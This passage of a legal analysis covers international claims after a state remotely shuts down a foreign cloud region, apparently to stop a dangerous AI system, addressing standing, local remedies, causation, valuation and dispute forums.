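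If B closes the region itself, however, the provider's home state could claim against B for the subsidiary's loss, but only if B had required a local company as a condition of doing business. The International Law Commission accepts that a state can impose such a requirement without writing it into a statute. A provider therefore has reason to keep any tender documents or letters in which officials insisted on a local company. If the provider created the subsidiary to save tax, its home state would have no claim under this exception.

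A treaty can allow broader claims. In *ELSI* (1989), the United States was able to claim against Italy over an Italian company owned by two American companies, relying on a treaty of friendship that protected American shareholders.

### How the provider's state and its customers' states can both claim

The provider and its customers may suffer different injuries from the same outage. B might claim for the subsidiary's damaged disks and lost rental income, and C for the hospital's canceled operations. Each state must show a breach of an obligation that protects it or its national. Article 46 then lets each injured state claim separately, without waiting for the others.

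B and C may not both recover the same money from A. If the hospital's $6 million loss includes $500,000 in fees that the provider later refunds, C should reduce its claim to $5.5 million, and B may add the $500,000 to the provider's loss.

The claimants should therefore compare their figures before they present them. After Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinated their claims from the start. Israel said one of the main reasons was to spare Bulgaria double claims. The International Law Commission expects states to coordinate in this way.

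It would be simpler if B could claim for every customer in the data center, as a ship's flag state can claim for a foreign crew. In the *Saiga* case (1999), Saint Vincent and the Grenadines recovered compensation from Guinea for a ship flying its flag and for the ship's Ukrainian crew. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated the ship and everyone involved in its operations as a single unit, reasoning that crews come from many countries and that separate claims would cause undue hardship.

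The same practical problem arises when one data center serves customers in forty countries. But the tribunal relied on the law of the sea convention, and no comparable treaty links a data center's customers to the host state. B may also be a poor representative if it ignored a warning. The customers' states could still agree to let one government negotiate for all of them.

### Whether the bank must sue in the acting state first

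Under the local remedies rule in draft article 14, D cannot present the bank's claim until the bank has tried A's courts. The Uruguayan lawyer Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, quoted in a 2001 report to the United Nations, based the rule on respect for the sovereignty and jurisdiction of the state whose courts can deal with the matter.

The bank must appeal as far as it can. If A's highest court chooses which cases to hear, the bank must ask it to hear this one. The bank must also use any administrative procedure that can lead to a binding decision, though it need not ask for mercy and usually need not complain to an ombudsman. It must raise the essence of the international claim in the local case and present its evidence there, because D cannot later repair a case the bank prepared badly.

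Draft article 15 contains five exceptions. The bank need not sue, or need not continue, if:

- A's courts offer no reasonable possibility of effective redress;
- A is responsible for undue delay;
- the bank had no relevant connection with A when the injury occurred;
- something manifestly prevents the bank from suing; or
- A has waived the rule.

The exception for ineffective courts could matter a great deal here, because it would apply if A's law stopped judges from reviewing cyber operations abroad, or if a settled line of decisions went against claimants like the bank. High costs and a low chance of winning are not enough. D could also ask A to waive the rule when the two states agree to arbitrate. It should get the waiver in writing, because in *ELSI* the Court refused to assume that states had silently given up such an important rule.

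#### Whether a cloud customer has a relevant connection with A

Draft article 15(c) would help the bank most, because it applies even if A's courts work well. The International Law Commission had in mind people harmed by a foreign state with which they had no connection, such as those whose land received fallout from Chernobyl. Unlike someone who moves to a country or does business there, they had not accepted the risk of being harmed by it, so they could not be expected to use its courts.

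The bank can argue that it is in the same position. It is in D, it rented servers in B, and A reached those servers from outside. The bank chose to depend on B, but the exception concerns connections with the state alleged to be responsible.

A will look for a connection between itself and the bank. If the provider's parent is a company from A, the bank may have signed a contract under A's law that sends disputes to A's courts. A would then argue that the bank knowingly relied on a company subject to A's orders and agreed to litigate in A. Many customers could face this argument if the United States were the acting state, because American companies operate a large share of the data centers outside the United States.

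The bank has a good reply if A broke into the servers. The bank agreed to sue the provider in A over matters such as bills and poor service, but A's cyber unit was not a party to that contract. The Commission requires a connection related in some way to the injury, so a branch in A that never used the region shouldn't count either. A's argument is stronger if A ordered the provider to switch off the region, because the bank's choice of provider then exposed the bank to A's power.

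The larger difficulty is that the exception may not be settled law. The Commission admits that neither court decisions nor state practice gives clear guidance. Tribunals applied the local remedies rule in the *Finnish Ships* and *Ambatielos* arbitrations even though there was no voluntary connection. Canada did not insist on the rule in *Trail Smelter*, when fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States, but that may have been because the United States was claiming for an injury to itself.

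In the worked case, the bank should win this argument if a tribunal accepts the exception at all. The bank would still be prudent to start a case in A while D gives notice of its claim. If the tribunal rejected the exception three years later, the deadline for suing in A might have passed.

### Notice, waiver and delay

Article 43 requires a claimant to notify the responsible state of its claim. Condemning the takedown at the United Nations does not amount to a claim, because a state can protest without asking for anything. In the notice, the claimant should state what A must do and what form of reparation it wants.

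Notice of a claim need not be in writing. When Nauru claimed against Australia over mined-out phosphate land, the International Court of Justice took account of press reports that Nauru's president had raised the matter in an independence day speech in 1968. Nauru did not write to Australia's prime minister about it until 1983, and the Court still accepted the case. A claimant should still send a formal note if it can, and keep proof that A received it.

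Under Article 45, a state can lose its claim by waiving it. The waiver must be clear, but a claimant can give up more than it meant to. In the *Russian Indemnity* case, Russia repeatedly demanded the outstanding capital of a debt without mentioning interest. Turkey paid the capital, and the tribunal held that Russia had abandoned its claim to the interest. C's notice should therefore reserve interest, the patients' claims and any loss that C has not yet measured.

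A waiver may also be invalid if it rests on a serious mistake of fact. If C waived its claim because it believed A's statement that a cable fault had caused the outage, C could try to set the waiver aside.

A state can also lose a claim by waiting so long that it appears to have dropped it. International law has no general time limit. The umpire in the *Tagliaferro* case accepted a claim after 31 years because the other government had known about it from the beginning. The main question is whether the delay harmed the other side, for example by making evidence harder to find. Operators may not keep server logs for long, so A would have good reason to object to a late claim. Early notice largely avoids this problem, even if negotiations then take years.

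### Several responsible states

If A and an ally carried out the takedown jointly, C could hold either responsible for the whole operation under Article 47. An ally that only supplied access codes would be responsible for its own assistance.

Whether one state must pay the full amount is less certain. Australia had administered Nauru together with the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and argued that Nauru could not sue it alone. The Court disagreed, but left open whether Australia would owe all the damages or only part. Australia then settled for an amount equal to Nauru's full claim, payable in installments, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

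C cannot collect more than its loss. If the ally pays $4 million for the hospital, C can recover only the remaining $2 million from A. A and the ally may then dispute their shares, but C does not have to wait for them to agree.

C might also claim against B for ignoring the warning. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania was responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines that Yugoslavia had apparently laid, and nobody suggested that Yugoslavia's part reduced this responsibility. But the mines damaged the ships that Albania had failed to warn. C would have to show that B owed it a duty to act against the AI system, and that this duty covered a loss that A caused by its own decision.

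### What uninjured states may demand

Article 48 lets a state that suffered no injury complain about the breach of an obligation that protects a collective interest, or of one owed to the international community as a whole, such as the ban on aggression. A state's obligation to respect another state's sovereignty normally protects only that other state, so third states will rarely be able to use this article after a remote takedown.

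If states other than the injured state can bring a claim, they may demand that the breach stop, ask for assurances that it will not happen again, and claim reparation for the injured state or other victims. The hosting region would be running again after 72 hours, so the assurances would matter more than an order to stop.

A state's right to claim compensation on behalf of others is still uncertain. The International Law Commission acknowledged in 2001 that this part of Article 48 went somewhat beyond existing law. In July 2026 Oyarzábal listed as still open whether an uninjured state may seek compensation for an injured one, and whether compensation remains available after another state has asked only for the breach to end. C should therefore present its own claim rather than rely on another state to recover the money.

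### Patients whose state declines to claim

The hospital's $6 million does not include the harm to a patient whose operation came too late. The claim for that harm belongs to the patient's state of nationality, so C cannot normally claim for a patient who is a tourist from F.

Draft article 8 would let C claim for refugees and stateless people who live lawfully and habitually in C both when the injury occurs and when C presents the claim. An English court said in 2006 that this rule was not yet part of international law.

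Patients have a strong case for bypassing A's courts. They had even less to do with A than the bank did, because the hospital chose the cloud provider. A patient who could not possibly pay for a lawsuit in A might also rely on the exception for people who are manifestly unable to sue.

The greater obstacle may be the patient's own government. International law allows a state to refuse to claim for any reason, including a wish to stay on good terms with A. Draft article 19 recommends, but does not require, that states consider claiming after a significant injury and consult the victim. National law may give the patient more protection. South Africa's Constitutional Court said in *Kaunda* (2004) that a court could review the government's refusal to help a citizen facing gross human rights abuse. That reasoning would probably apply to a canceled operation only if the cancellation caused very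 serious harm.

Even if a claim succeeds, the patient may not be paid. Draft article 19 recommends that the state pass on the compensation after reasonable deductions, and in practice states usually do. But the International Law Commission found no settled duty to do so, and when governments settle many claims for a lump sum, individuals often receive much less than they claimed. Before their government settles, patients should ask how it will divide the money. If it won't claim at all, they will need a procedure they can use themselves.

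### Claimants in the worked case

The table assumes that A disabled the region remotely and that the claim is against A. "Unless excepted" means that an exception in draft article 15 may apply.

| Who suffered the loss | Who may claim | Must the victim sue in A first? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital run by C's health ministry ($6 million) | C, for its own injury | No | Showing that A broke an obligation to C |
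| Hospital that is legally independent ($6 million) | C, probably through diplomatic protection | Yes, unless excepted | Finding a rule that protects the hospital |
| Patients | Each patient's state of nationality | Yes, unless excepted | The state may decline to claim |
| Bank ($20 million) | D, through diplomatic protection | Yes, unless excepted | A probably broke no obligation that covers the bank |
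| Bank's shareholders in F | No state, unless A infringed the shareholders' own rights | Yes, if F has a claim, unless excepted | The bank's loss is not legally theirs |
| Registry ($4 million) | E, for its own injury | No | Showing interference with a governmental function |
| Provider's subsidiary incorporated in B | B, through diplomatic protection | Yes, unless excepted | Finding a rule that protects the company; B's consent, if it gave any |

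## Proving the loss and putting a figure on it

Even if C is entitled to claim for the hospital, it may recover very little, because it must also prove that the takedown caused the loss and that $6 million is the right figure. D and E must prove the same things for their own claims.

The rules on cause and amount belong to the law of reparation, so they apply directly to any hours of the takedown that A cannot justify. States have not agreed on such rules for a duty to pay under Article 27(b), so a tribunal would probably borrow these.

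### The causal test

The International Court of Justice awards compensation only if it finds "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It restated that test in *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), on the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim against Uganda over the war of 1998 to 2003.

The Congo argued that an unbroken chain of events from Uganda's invasion to the damage was enough. The Court disagreed and held that a state does not have to pay for everything that follows its unlawful use of force, because some losses are too remote. If a hospital cancels an operation because the patient's scans are on a server that A switched off, the link is direct. If the hospital's caterer then loses a week of orders and defaults on a loan, the chain is still unbroken, but a court would be very unlikely to compensate the lender.

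"Certain" refers to how sure the court can be that the link exists. It doesn't require proof beyond all doubt, because reparation aims to restore the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without the wrongful act.

Other tribunals use different terms, such as "proximate cause" or "foreseeability". The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided the two countries' claims from their war of 1998 to 2000, chose "proximate cause" and asked partly whether the state should have foreseen the damage. According to Oyarzábal, it also observed in 2007 that the choice of term often doesn't affect the outcome. It would matter little here, because A could easily have foreseen that a cloud region had customers.

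Which obligation A broke may matter more than the wording. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* lists, among the relevant factors, whether the harm falls within the purpose of the rule that was broken. If A violated C's sovereignty by causing a loss of function there, the hospital's outage is exactly the harm the rule concerns.

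Members of the Commission disagreed in July 2026: Paparinskis would keep the rules on causation separate from the obligation broken, but Oyarzábal thinks that is impossible. Oyarzábal relied on the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, in which the Court said that the causal standard may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the damage. The Court added that a claimant must prove causation to obtain reparation, but not to establish responsibility in the abstract. C could therefore win a declaration that A broke the law even if it failed to prove any loss.

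### How much evidence a court expects

Costa Rica's claim against Nicaragua shows how much of a claim can fail for lack of evidence. Nicaragua had sent troops into a Costa Rican wetland and dug channels there. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million, and Nicaragua said it owed no more than $188,504. In *Certain Activities (Judgment)* (2018), the International Court of Justice asked whether each type of damage existed, whether Nicaragua had caused it and what it was worth.

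Nicaragua had removed close to 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares, so the Court accepted that the wetland had lost timber, other raw materials, wildlife habitat and some of its capacity to absorb carbon. But Costa Rica had not shown that the site now protected the coast less well from floods and erosion, and it could not recover the cost of replacing all the soil because the channels had filled up again.

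The Court then rejected both sides' valuations and made its own overall assessment. Costa Rica had assumed that everything would take 50 years to recover, without clear evidence of the wetland's condition before the damage. Nicaragua had used the $309 per hectare that Costa Rica pays landowners each year to protect habitat, which measures what the owners give up rather than what the wetland provides. ESCR-Net, a human rights network, gives the final award as $378,890.59 including interest, less than 6 percent of what Costa Rica had asked for.

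The point about the wetland's earlier condition matters for C because, to prove what the hospital lost, C needs records of how many patients the hospital normally treats and how often its systems fail in an ordinary week.

A claimant does not need perfect accounts. The International Court of Justice quoted the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, which accepted an approximate figure as long as it was a reasonable inference from the evidence and not a guess. In the Congo's case the Court went further and awarded "global sums", meaning one lump sum for a whole category of damage. It described this as an exceptional method for cases where the evidence leaves no doubt that the wrongful act caused a real injury but does not allow a precise valuation. The sum must still fall within the range that the evidence suggests.

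The Congo did not have to name every victim or identify every building, but it recovered far less than it had claimed. IDSA's *International Law Matters* puts the total award at $325 million. The Congo had asked for $5.7 billion for damage to its economy alone, and the Court awarded nothing for that. The judges differed on the lump sums, and the International Law Commission may examine their legal basis as part of its work on compensation.

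The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission likewise explicitly accepted that bodies handling claims for very large numbers of people use a lower standard of proof and reduce payments to allow for the uncertainty. The Commission also initially proposed fixed amounts for different categories of individual claims, according to ASIL's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*.

That approach would suit a takedown that cut off ten thousand small businesses. It would suit C badly, because a tribunal will expect a single hospital in a country at peace to produce its payroll records, appointment lists and server logs.

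### Separating the takedown from a slow recovery

A will probably blame the cloud company for part of the outage, because service would return some hours after the power, as it did in London. Suppose A releases the region after 72 hours and the hospital's servers return ten hours later. A would say it caused the first 72 hours of loss and the provider caused the last ten.

C has a good argument about the ordinary part of the delay, because that part resulted directly from A's sudden shutdown. C's argument is weaker if the provider made a separate mistake, such as restoring the wrong copy of the hospital's records.

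Even then, A may be liable for the extra loss. The International Law Commission considers a state responsible for all consequences that are not too remote, unless the state can show that another cause produced a separable part of the injury. The Court held in 2022 that the existence of several causes did not by itself release Uganda from liability. Depending on the facts, one of several actors may have to pay for the whole loss, or a court may divide it among them.

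A court will not accept a percentage in place of evidence. The Congo wanted Uganda to pay for 45 percent of all the war damage in the country because, it said, Uganda had influenced 45 percent of its territory. The Court found that this had no basis in law or fact. C would face the same objection if it held A responsible for 45 percent of the hospital's losses because 45 percent of the hospital's software ran in the region.

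C's best evidence is a timeline that sets the hospital's monitoring logs beside the provider's incident report. If both show service stopping at the same minute, A will find it hard to suggest a different cause. C should document the recovery just as carefully. If most tenants were back within three hours and the hospital took ten, C has to explain the extra seven hours. C should also check for faults that began before the takedown and for maintenance the hospital had already planned.

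A will hold much of the evidence, especially if it acted covertly. Normally the party that alleges a fact must prove it, but the International Court of Justice applies that rule flexibly when the other side is better placed to establish the fact. The Court will not, however, presume that documents nobody has produced would have helped the claimant.

The Court required Uganda to disprove causation for damage in Ituri, a district it had occupied. C might argue that A should bear the same burden because A controlled the cloud region just as completely for three days. But the Court based Uganda's burden on an occupying power's duties toward the people under its control, and A had no comparable duty toward a data center's customers.

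A could also argue that the hospital would have lost service anyway, because the AI system was about to damage the same servers or B was about to close the region. This would reduce the claim if the evidence supported it, because compensation depends on what would probably have happened without the takedown. A would need firmer evidence than the general fear that led it to act.

### What outage studies can and cannot prove

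The best-known measurements are of the outage on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to check which American hospitals' online services had stopped responding. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. About a fifth of the affected services were ones that patients or the staff treating them used directly.

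CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected systems ran its software, and pointed out that Microsoft's cloud service had suffered a separate outage at about the same time. A would make the same objection to C. A scan from outside can show when a hospital's service stopped, but the hospital needs its own logs to show why.

Research on ransomware gives a better idea of what happens to patients. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, found that attacks on American hospitals reduced the number of patients treated by roughly 17 to 25 percent in the first week. Deaths rose among Medicare patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. Ransomware usually disrupts a hospital for longer than 72 hours and often disables its internal systems, so these figures probably overstate the effect of losing rented servers for three days.

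C could use such studies to show that its account is plausible, for example that the hospital treated a fifth fewer patients, but not to prove that a particular patient died because of the takedown.

Cost estimates are even less useful. Parametrix, an insurance company that specializes in cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. That figure comes from a model and covers a whole group of companies, and the International Court of Justice has been skeptical of such models. In its case against Uganda, the Congo supported its economic claim with a study by two experts from the University of Kinshasa, who had adapted a model of how wars affect growth. Uganda hired the two economists who had designed the model, and they criticized how the study used it. The Court concluded that a method meant to show general trends was not reliable enough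 to support an award.

A claim that multiplied 72 hours by an industry average for the cost of downtime would deserve the same treatment, as would a claim by D for a dip in its national economy. The Court left open whether a state can ever recover that kind of loss, but D would first have to separate the effect of one bank's outage from everything else that affected the economy that week.

### Which losses count

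#### The hospital

If the hospital postpones an operation for two weeks but still performs it and receives the payment, it has not lost the fee. C can claim the fee only if the patient went elsewhere or the hospital never recovered the lost capacity. C can also claim the extra costs of the delay, such as weekend shifts to clear the backlog, transfers to other hospitals, and temporary staff to carry test results between wards.

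In Costa Rica's case, the Court refused to compensate the regular salaries of officials who had dealt with Nicaragua's incursion, because Costa Rica would have paid them anyway. It accepted that the cost of overtime or extra staff could qualify. If a public hospital claimed three days of its whole payroll because staff could not work normally, a tribunal would probably reject most of that amount.

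The patients' own injuries are a separate loss. If the patient's state brings the claim, a tribunal can award compensation for medical bills, lost earnings and pain caused by late treatment. C must show with medical evidence that the delay made the patient's condition worse. This may be the hardest causal question in the dispute when the patient was already seriously ill.

#### The bank

The bank's $12 million in lost profit will attract the closest scrutiny, because many of its customers will have delayed their payments until the fourth day. The bank should compare its income during the outage and for some weeks afterwards with its income in the same period of earlier years, then subtract the costs it saved from any shortfall.

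The International Court of Justice has been strict about proof of lost income. In 2012 it awarded $85,000 for the non-material harm Ahmadou Sadio Diallo suffered from his detention and expulsion, but nothing for his lost earnings, because Guinea had not proved them. Oyarzábal recalls that one judge, Abdulqawi Yusuf, would have used fairness to set the amount once Guinea had proved the injury and its cause. A bank that couldn't prove its lost income would get less sympathy than Diallo did, because keeping accounts is part of a bank's work.

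Refunds to customers count as losses if the law or a contract required the bank to pay them. Goodwill payments are more doubtful. If the bank sent every customer $20 to protect its reputation, A would argue this was a marketing decision, and D would have to show that the payments prevented a larger loss. The bank also cannot claim the same money twice, for example by counting a refunded $5 fee both as a refund and as lost profit.

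#### The registry

A government office usually has no profit to lose, so most of E's $4 million will be extra expense. E may have had to pay staff overtime to type three days of paper forms into the system, or hire specialists to rebuild damaged files. These costs resemble the cost of restoring the wetland, and the same limit applies. E cannot charge A for rebuilding files that the provider's software repaired automatically, or for a better system than the one it had.

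E cannot put a price on the insult to its sovereignty either. The usual remedy between states is satisfaction, often a court's declaration that the other state broke the law.

### Customers that kept no backup

A will ask why the bank had no copy of its systems in another region. Two rules that apply at different times could reduce the claim.

Under Article 39, a tribunal must take account of any willful or negligent act or omission by the injured state, or by the person it claims for, that contributed to the harm. The International Law Commission explains this as a lack of due care by victims for their own property or rights. The rule would cover a bank that ignored a regulator's order to keep a working backup.

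Mitigation concerns what the victim did to limit its losses after the shutdown. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice said that an injured state cannot recover for damage it could have avoided by taking necessary measures. The Commission does not treat mitigation as a true duty. Nobody can sue the hospital for failing to limit its losses, but C cannot recover the part the hospital could reasonably have prevented. If the hospital had a tested paper procedure and nobody used it until the second day, A should not have to pay for all of the first day's losses.

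The cost of reasonable efforts to limit the damage is recoverable, in principle even if those efforts fail. A's secrecy also helps the claimants, because a hospital that does not know whether an outage will last two hours or three days can hardly be blamed for waiting before it moves to another provider.

Whether having no backup was negligent depends on the customer. A large bank can afford a backup in a second region, and its regulator probably expects one, but a rural clinic may not have the money. A tribunal should also ask whether the missing backup would have worked. A backup in another zone of the same region failed some customers in London, and it would not have helped against A, which disabled the whole region.

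D can also argue, on principle, that people do not normally have to plan for a foreign government disabling their servers. A can reply that the cause of the outage doesn't matter, because a careful bank prepares for fires and power cuts, and the same backup would have covered this outage. A's reply seems stronger for a bank than for almost any other customer.

No formula sets the size of the reduction. In *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2012), an investment tribunal cut the damages by 25 percent because the oil company had transferred part of its interest without the required government approval. In *MTD v. Chile* (2004), another tribunal cut them by half because the investors had taken unwise business risks. The worked case reduces the bank's damages by a quarter and assumes that the hospital and the registry were not negligent. If the same missing backup is grounds for a deduction both under Article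 39 and for failure to mitigate, a tribunal should make the deduction only once.

### Service credits and insurance

Cloud contracts often give customers a service credit after an outage, usually a percentage of the monthly bill. The claimant has to subtract this credit from its claim, because the credit already covers that part of the loss. These credits tend to be small. A hospital that pays $100,000 a month and receives a 25 percent credit would reduce its $6 million claim by $25,000.

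Insurance is more difficult, and the Articles have no specific rule on it. Suppose the bank's insurer pays $5 million. A would argue that the bank has lost only $15 million. D would answer that the bank paid premiums to protect itself, not A. In many domestic legal systems, the insurer takes over the claim for the amount it paid, so the wrongdoer still pays in full and the victim does not recover twice.

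A tribunal could reach the same result only if a state may claim for the insurer. If the insurer is incorporated in another state, D may be unable to recover that $5 million, and the insurer's state would have to decide whether to pursue it. D should check the policy before presenting the claim.

The insurer may have paid nothing. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. One hospital's outage would probably not meet that description, but an insurer might still dispute the claim for years. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the losses it attributed to the CrowdStrike failure. A should therefore get a deduction only for money that an insurer has already paid.

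### Valuation, interest and crippling awards

Shao, in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, calls the general rules on compensation "strikingly thin and abstract". Investment tribunals have filled the gap with methods for valuing a business, above all discounted cash flow, which estimates future income and converts it to present value. Oyarzábal warned the International Law Commission in July 2026 against treating discounted cash flow as the general method, because it measures what an asset is worth rather than what the injury cost.

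The warning applies well to an outage. A left the bank in business, so there is no reason to value the whole bank. A fall in the bank's market value would also be a poor measure of the loss, because it would reflect investors' estimates of the same lost income that D is already claiming, along with many other things.

Interest can add a great deal if the dispute lasts for years. At 4 percent, $30 million grows by $6 million in five years with simple interest and by about $6.5 million with interest compounded yearly. Oyarzábal doubts that compound interest belongs outside investment cases and stresses that no interest is automatic. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), the government had taken land worth $4.15 million, and 22 years later the investor received about $16 million, mostly interest. The International Court of Justice awarded the Congo no interest for the years before its judgment,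 because the lump sums already allowed for the passage of time.

The Commission is also considering whether to limit awards that a state cannot afford. Uganda argued that it should not have to pay more than it could afford, but the Court found that Uganda could pay the total and left the question open. A state able to disable a foreign cloud region can almost certainly pay $30 million. The limit could matter if thousands of the region's customers claimed and the total reached tens of billions of dollars.

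Oyarzábal's other suggestion, that a legitimate public purpose might affect the amount of compensation, would help A even with a small claim, although his concern was that large awards discourage states from protecting the public. But the plea of necessity already takes A's purpose into account. If a tribunal has found that A went further than the danger required, it should not reduce compensation for the excess because of that same danger.

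### The worked case under three measures

The totals below assume that each loss built up evenly over the 72 hours and that the claimants have proved every dollar. They also assume that D has found a treaty right that protects the bank, though it probably has not.

| Legal finding | What A pays for | Hospital | Bank | Registry | Total | Total if the bank loses a quarter for having no backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
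| No justification covers any of the takedown | Full reparation | $6 million | $20 million | $4 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| Necessity covers all 72 hours, but A must still pay for material loss | Everything except lost profit | $6 million | $8 million | $4 million | $18 million | $16 million |
| Necessity covers the first 48 hours, and A owes nothing for them | Loss from the 24 unnecessary hours | $2 million | $6.7 million | $1.3 million | $10 million | $8.3 million |

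Without the bank, the reading of "material loss" makes no difference, since only the bank is claiming lost profit.

The $18 million figure depends on a disputed reading of Article 27(b). A would point out that the International Law Commission called material loss narrower than the damage covered by reparation. A would also argue that when neither side did anything wrong, it is fair to reimburse the other's expenses but not to guarantee its profits. D would reply that lawyers normally contrast material damage with moral damage, such as pain or insult, and that lost income is plainly material in that sense. On D's reading, A would owe the full $30 million even for a justified takedown.

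D has the better argument from the wording, because leaving out moral damage is enough to narrow the term. The International Law Commission's 2024 plan for its work on compensation expressly excluded Article 27(b), so the Commission would have to reverse that choice to settle the point. The deduction for the missing backup is also less certain in this row, because Article 39 concerns reparation and a tribunal could apply it to a justified act only by analogy.

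A tribunal might combine the second and third findings, holding that necessity covers only the first 48 hours and that A must pay for the material loss from that period. A would then owe $12 million for those hours, excluding lost profit, and $10 million in full reparation for the last 24 hours. The total would be $22 million, or $19 million after the bank's deduction.

Even if its plea of necessity fails completely, A may try to limit compensation to $10 million. It would argue that it could lawfully have carried out the 48-hour operation, so two-thirds of the loss would have happened anyway. The Court rejected a similar argument from Uganda about damage that others had caused in Ituri, but it did so because of Uganda's special duties as an occupier, so the argument remains open to A. C should answer that A never carried out the shorter operation and cannot rely on a justification for something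 it did not do. Some treaties on emergency measures limit payment to the excess, but A would need one that applied.

Real losses will build up unevenly, and this matters most for the third measure. If $3 million of the bank's loss went on repairing data that the sudden shutdown damaged in the first minute, a 48-hour takedown would have caused the same damage. The bank's share for the last 24 hours would be a third of the remaining $17 million, or about $5.7 million instead of $6.7 million. The hospital's costs may have been highest on the third day, because staff can postpone routine work for a day or two but then have to postpone urgent cases. Each claimant should therefore record its losses by the hour, or at least by the day.

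## Claims between governments: courts, arbitration and claims commissions

An international court or tribunal can rule on A's conduct only with A's consent. The foreign ministries of C, D and E should therefore begin with the cheapest methods, which A is also most likely to accept.

### Notice and negotiation

Some states accept cases before the International Court of Justice only if the claimant has given six months' written notice that it intends to sue. C should find out whether A is one of them before sending the note that opens the claim, because the note may also have to include that notice.

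The three claimants should negotiate together. Each will ask A what the danger was and why the takedown lasted 72 hours, and A would probably rather answer once, in private. Joint talks are also D's best chance of getting any money, because A may agree to pay a single sum, perhaps without admitting fault, instead of working out which claims would have won.

Before the talks start, C should ask A to agree in writing to preserve its logs and not to treat the time spent negotiating as delay.

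### Inquiry and mediation

If the governments mainly disagree about the facts, they can appoint a commission of inquiry, which finds out what happened but does not normally decide who owes what. In October 1904, Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British trawlers, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia asked five admirals to investigate. They found that no torpedo boats had been there and that the firing was unjustified, and Russia paid about £65,000.

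An inquiry would suit a hosting takedown because so much depends on technical facts. C and A may disagree about when the AI system stopped, whether the 48-hour operation would have worked, and whether the system threatened C as well. A small panel of engineers with security clearance could examine A's evidence without publishing it.

A mediator proposes terms that neither side has to accept. Algeria mediated the 1981 agreement between Iran and the United States, which created a tribunal for claims arising from the Iranian revolution. *International Claims Commissions as Reparations* (Giorgetti 2025) reports that the tribunal received almost 4,000 claims. A mediator could similarly help C and A agree on who should decide the claims.

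### Arbitration by agreement

Arbitration produces a binding decision. The two states sign a special agreement that sets out how to choose the arbitrators, what question they must answer and what law they should apply. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), an organization in The Hague that provides administrative support to tribunals, administered 251 cases in 2025, 53 of them new. Many of its cases involve companies, so the total is weak evidence of how willing governments are to arbitrate with each other.

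The agreement appeals to C mainly because it can deal with the gap in Article 27(b), and *Trail Smelter* shows how. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage the smelter's fumes had done in the United States before 1932, and the tribunal later awarded $78,000 for damage after that. In 1941 the tribunal also set rules for running the smelter and said that if the fumes caused damage even when the smelter followed the rules, an indemnity should be paid, provided the two governments made arrangements for handling such claims.

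C and A could similarly ask a tribunal to assume that the first 48 hours were justified and decide only what A should pay for the harm done in that time, under law and fairness. A would avoid a public finding that it broke the law and would not have to prove how dangerous the AI system was. C would not have to prove a customary duty to pay that may not exist.

A can simply refuse, however, and it has less reason to agree if C has no court to turn to instead.

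### The International Court of Justice

A state can consent to the Court's jurisdiction by special agreement, through a treaty, by a general declaration made in advance, or by accepting a case after another state has filed it. France accepted a case that Djibouti filed against it in 2006, but A would have little reason to do the same.

In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) counts 74 states with a general declaration, less than 40 percent of the UN's members. Of those declarations, 58 contain at least one substantive reservation, meaning a category of dispute that the state refuses to let the Court decide. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has a general declaration.

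The table gives the position of several states that might carry out a takedown or claim for one.

| State | General acceptance | What matters after a takedown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None; ended in 1986 after *Nicaragua* | C would need a treaty or a special agreement |
| China | None | Same |
| Russia | None | Same |
| United Kingdom | Yes, since 2017 in its current form | No exclusion for security operations, but excludes Commonwealth countries and requires six months' notice |
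| Canada | Yes, since 2023 in its current form | Much the same as the United Kingdom |
| Germany | Yes | Excludes disputes over sending armed forces abroad or using German territory for military purposes |
| India | Yes | Excludes Commonwealth countries, and disputes over hostilities, self-defense and similar measures |
| Japan | Yes | No exclusion for security operations |
| Singapore | None | Needs a treaty or a special agreement to sue |

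Germany's reservation could cover a military cyber unit working from a German base, though perhaps not an intelligence agency. It also limits Germany as a claimant, because reservations are reciprocal. If Germany sued Japan over a takedown by a Japanese military unit, Japan could rely on Germany's exclusion as if it were its own.

#### How a state can escape before the case begins

The British declaration is less useful to C than it looks. The text, on the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) page, lets the government add a reservation with immediate effect. A claimant must give six months' notice of its case, so the United Kingdom would have time to exclude it. Penny reaches the same conclusion about Canada, whose notice clause is almost identical. Langrish, the British government's legal adviser, nevertheless cites the declaration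 as proof of support for the Court in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*. Penny's assessment seems more accurate, although excluding a case this way would be embarrassing.

A state planning a takedown could change its declaration before it acts. On 10 May 1994, Canada excluded from its declaration disputes over its enforcement measures against fishing vessels in part of the northwest Atlantic. A controversial law on those measures took effect two days later. Canadian officials seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas the following year. Spain sued, and the Court held that it had no jurisdiction because of Canada's reservation.

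Many other states have given up this freedom by promising that changes to their declarations will take effect only after six months. The Court enforces these promises. When the United States tried in 1984 to exclude disputes with Central American states, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the Court held it to the six-month notice period.

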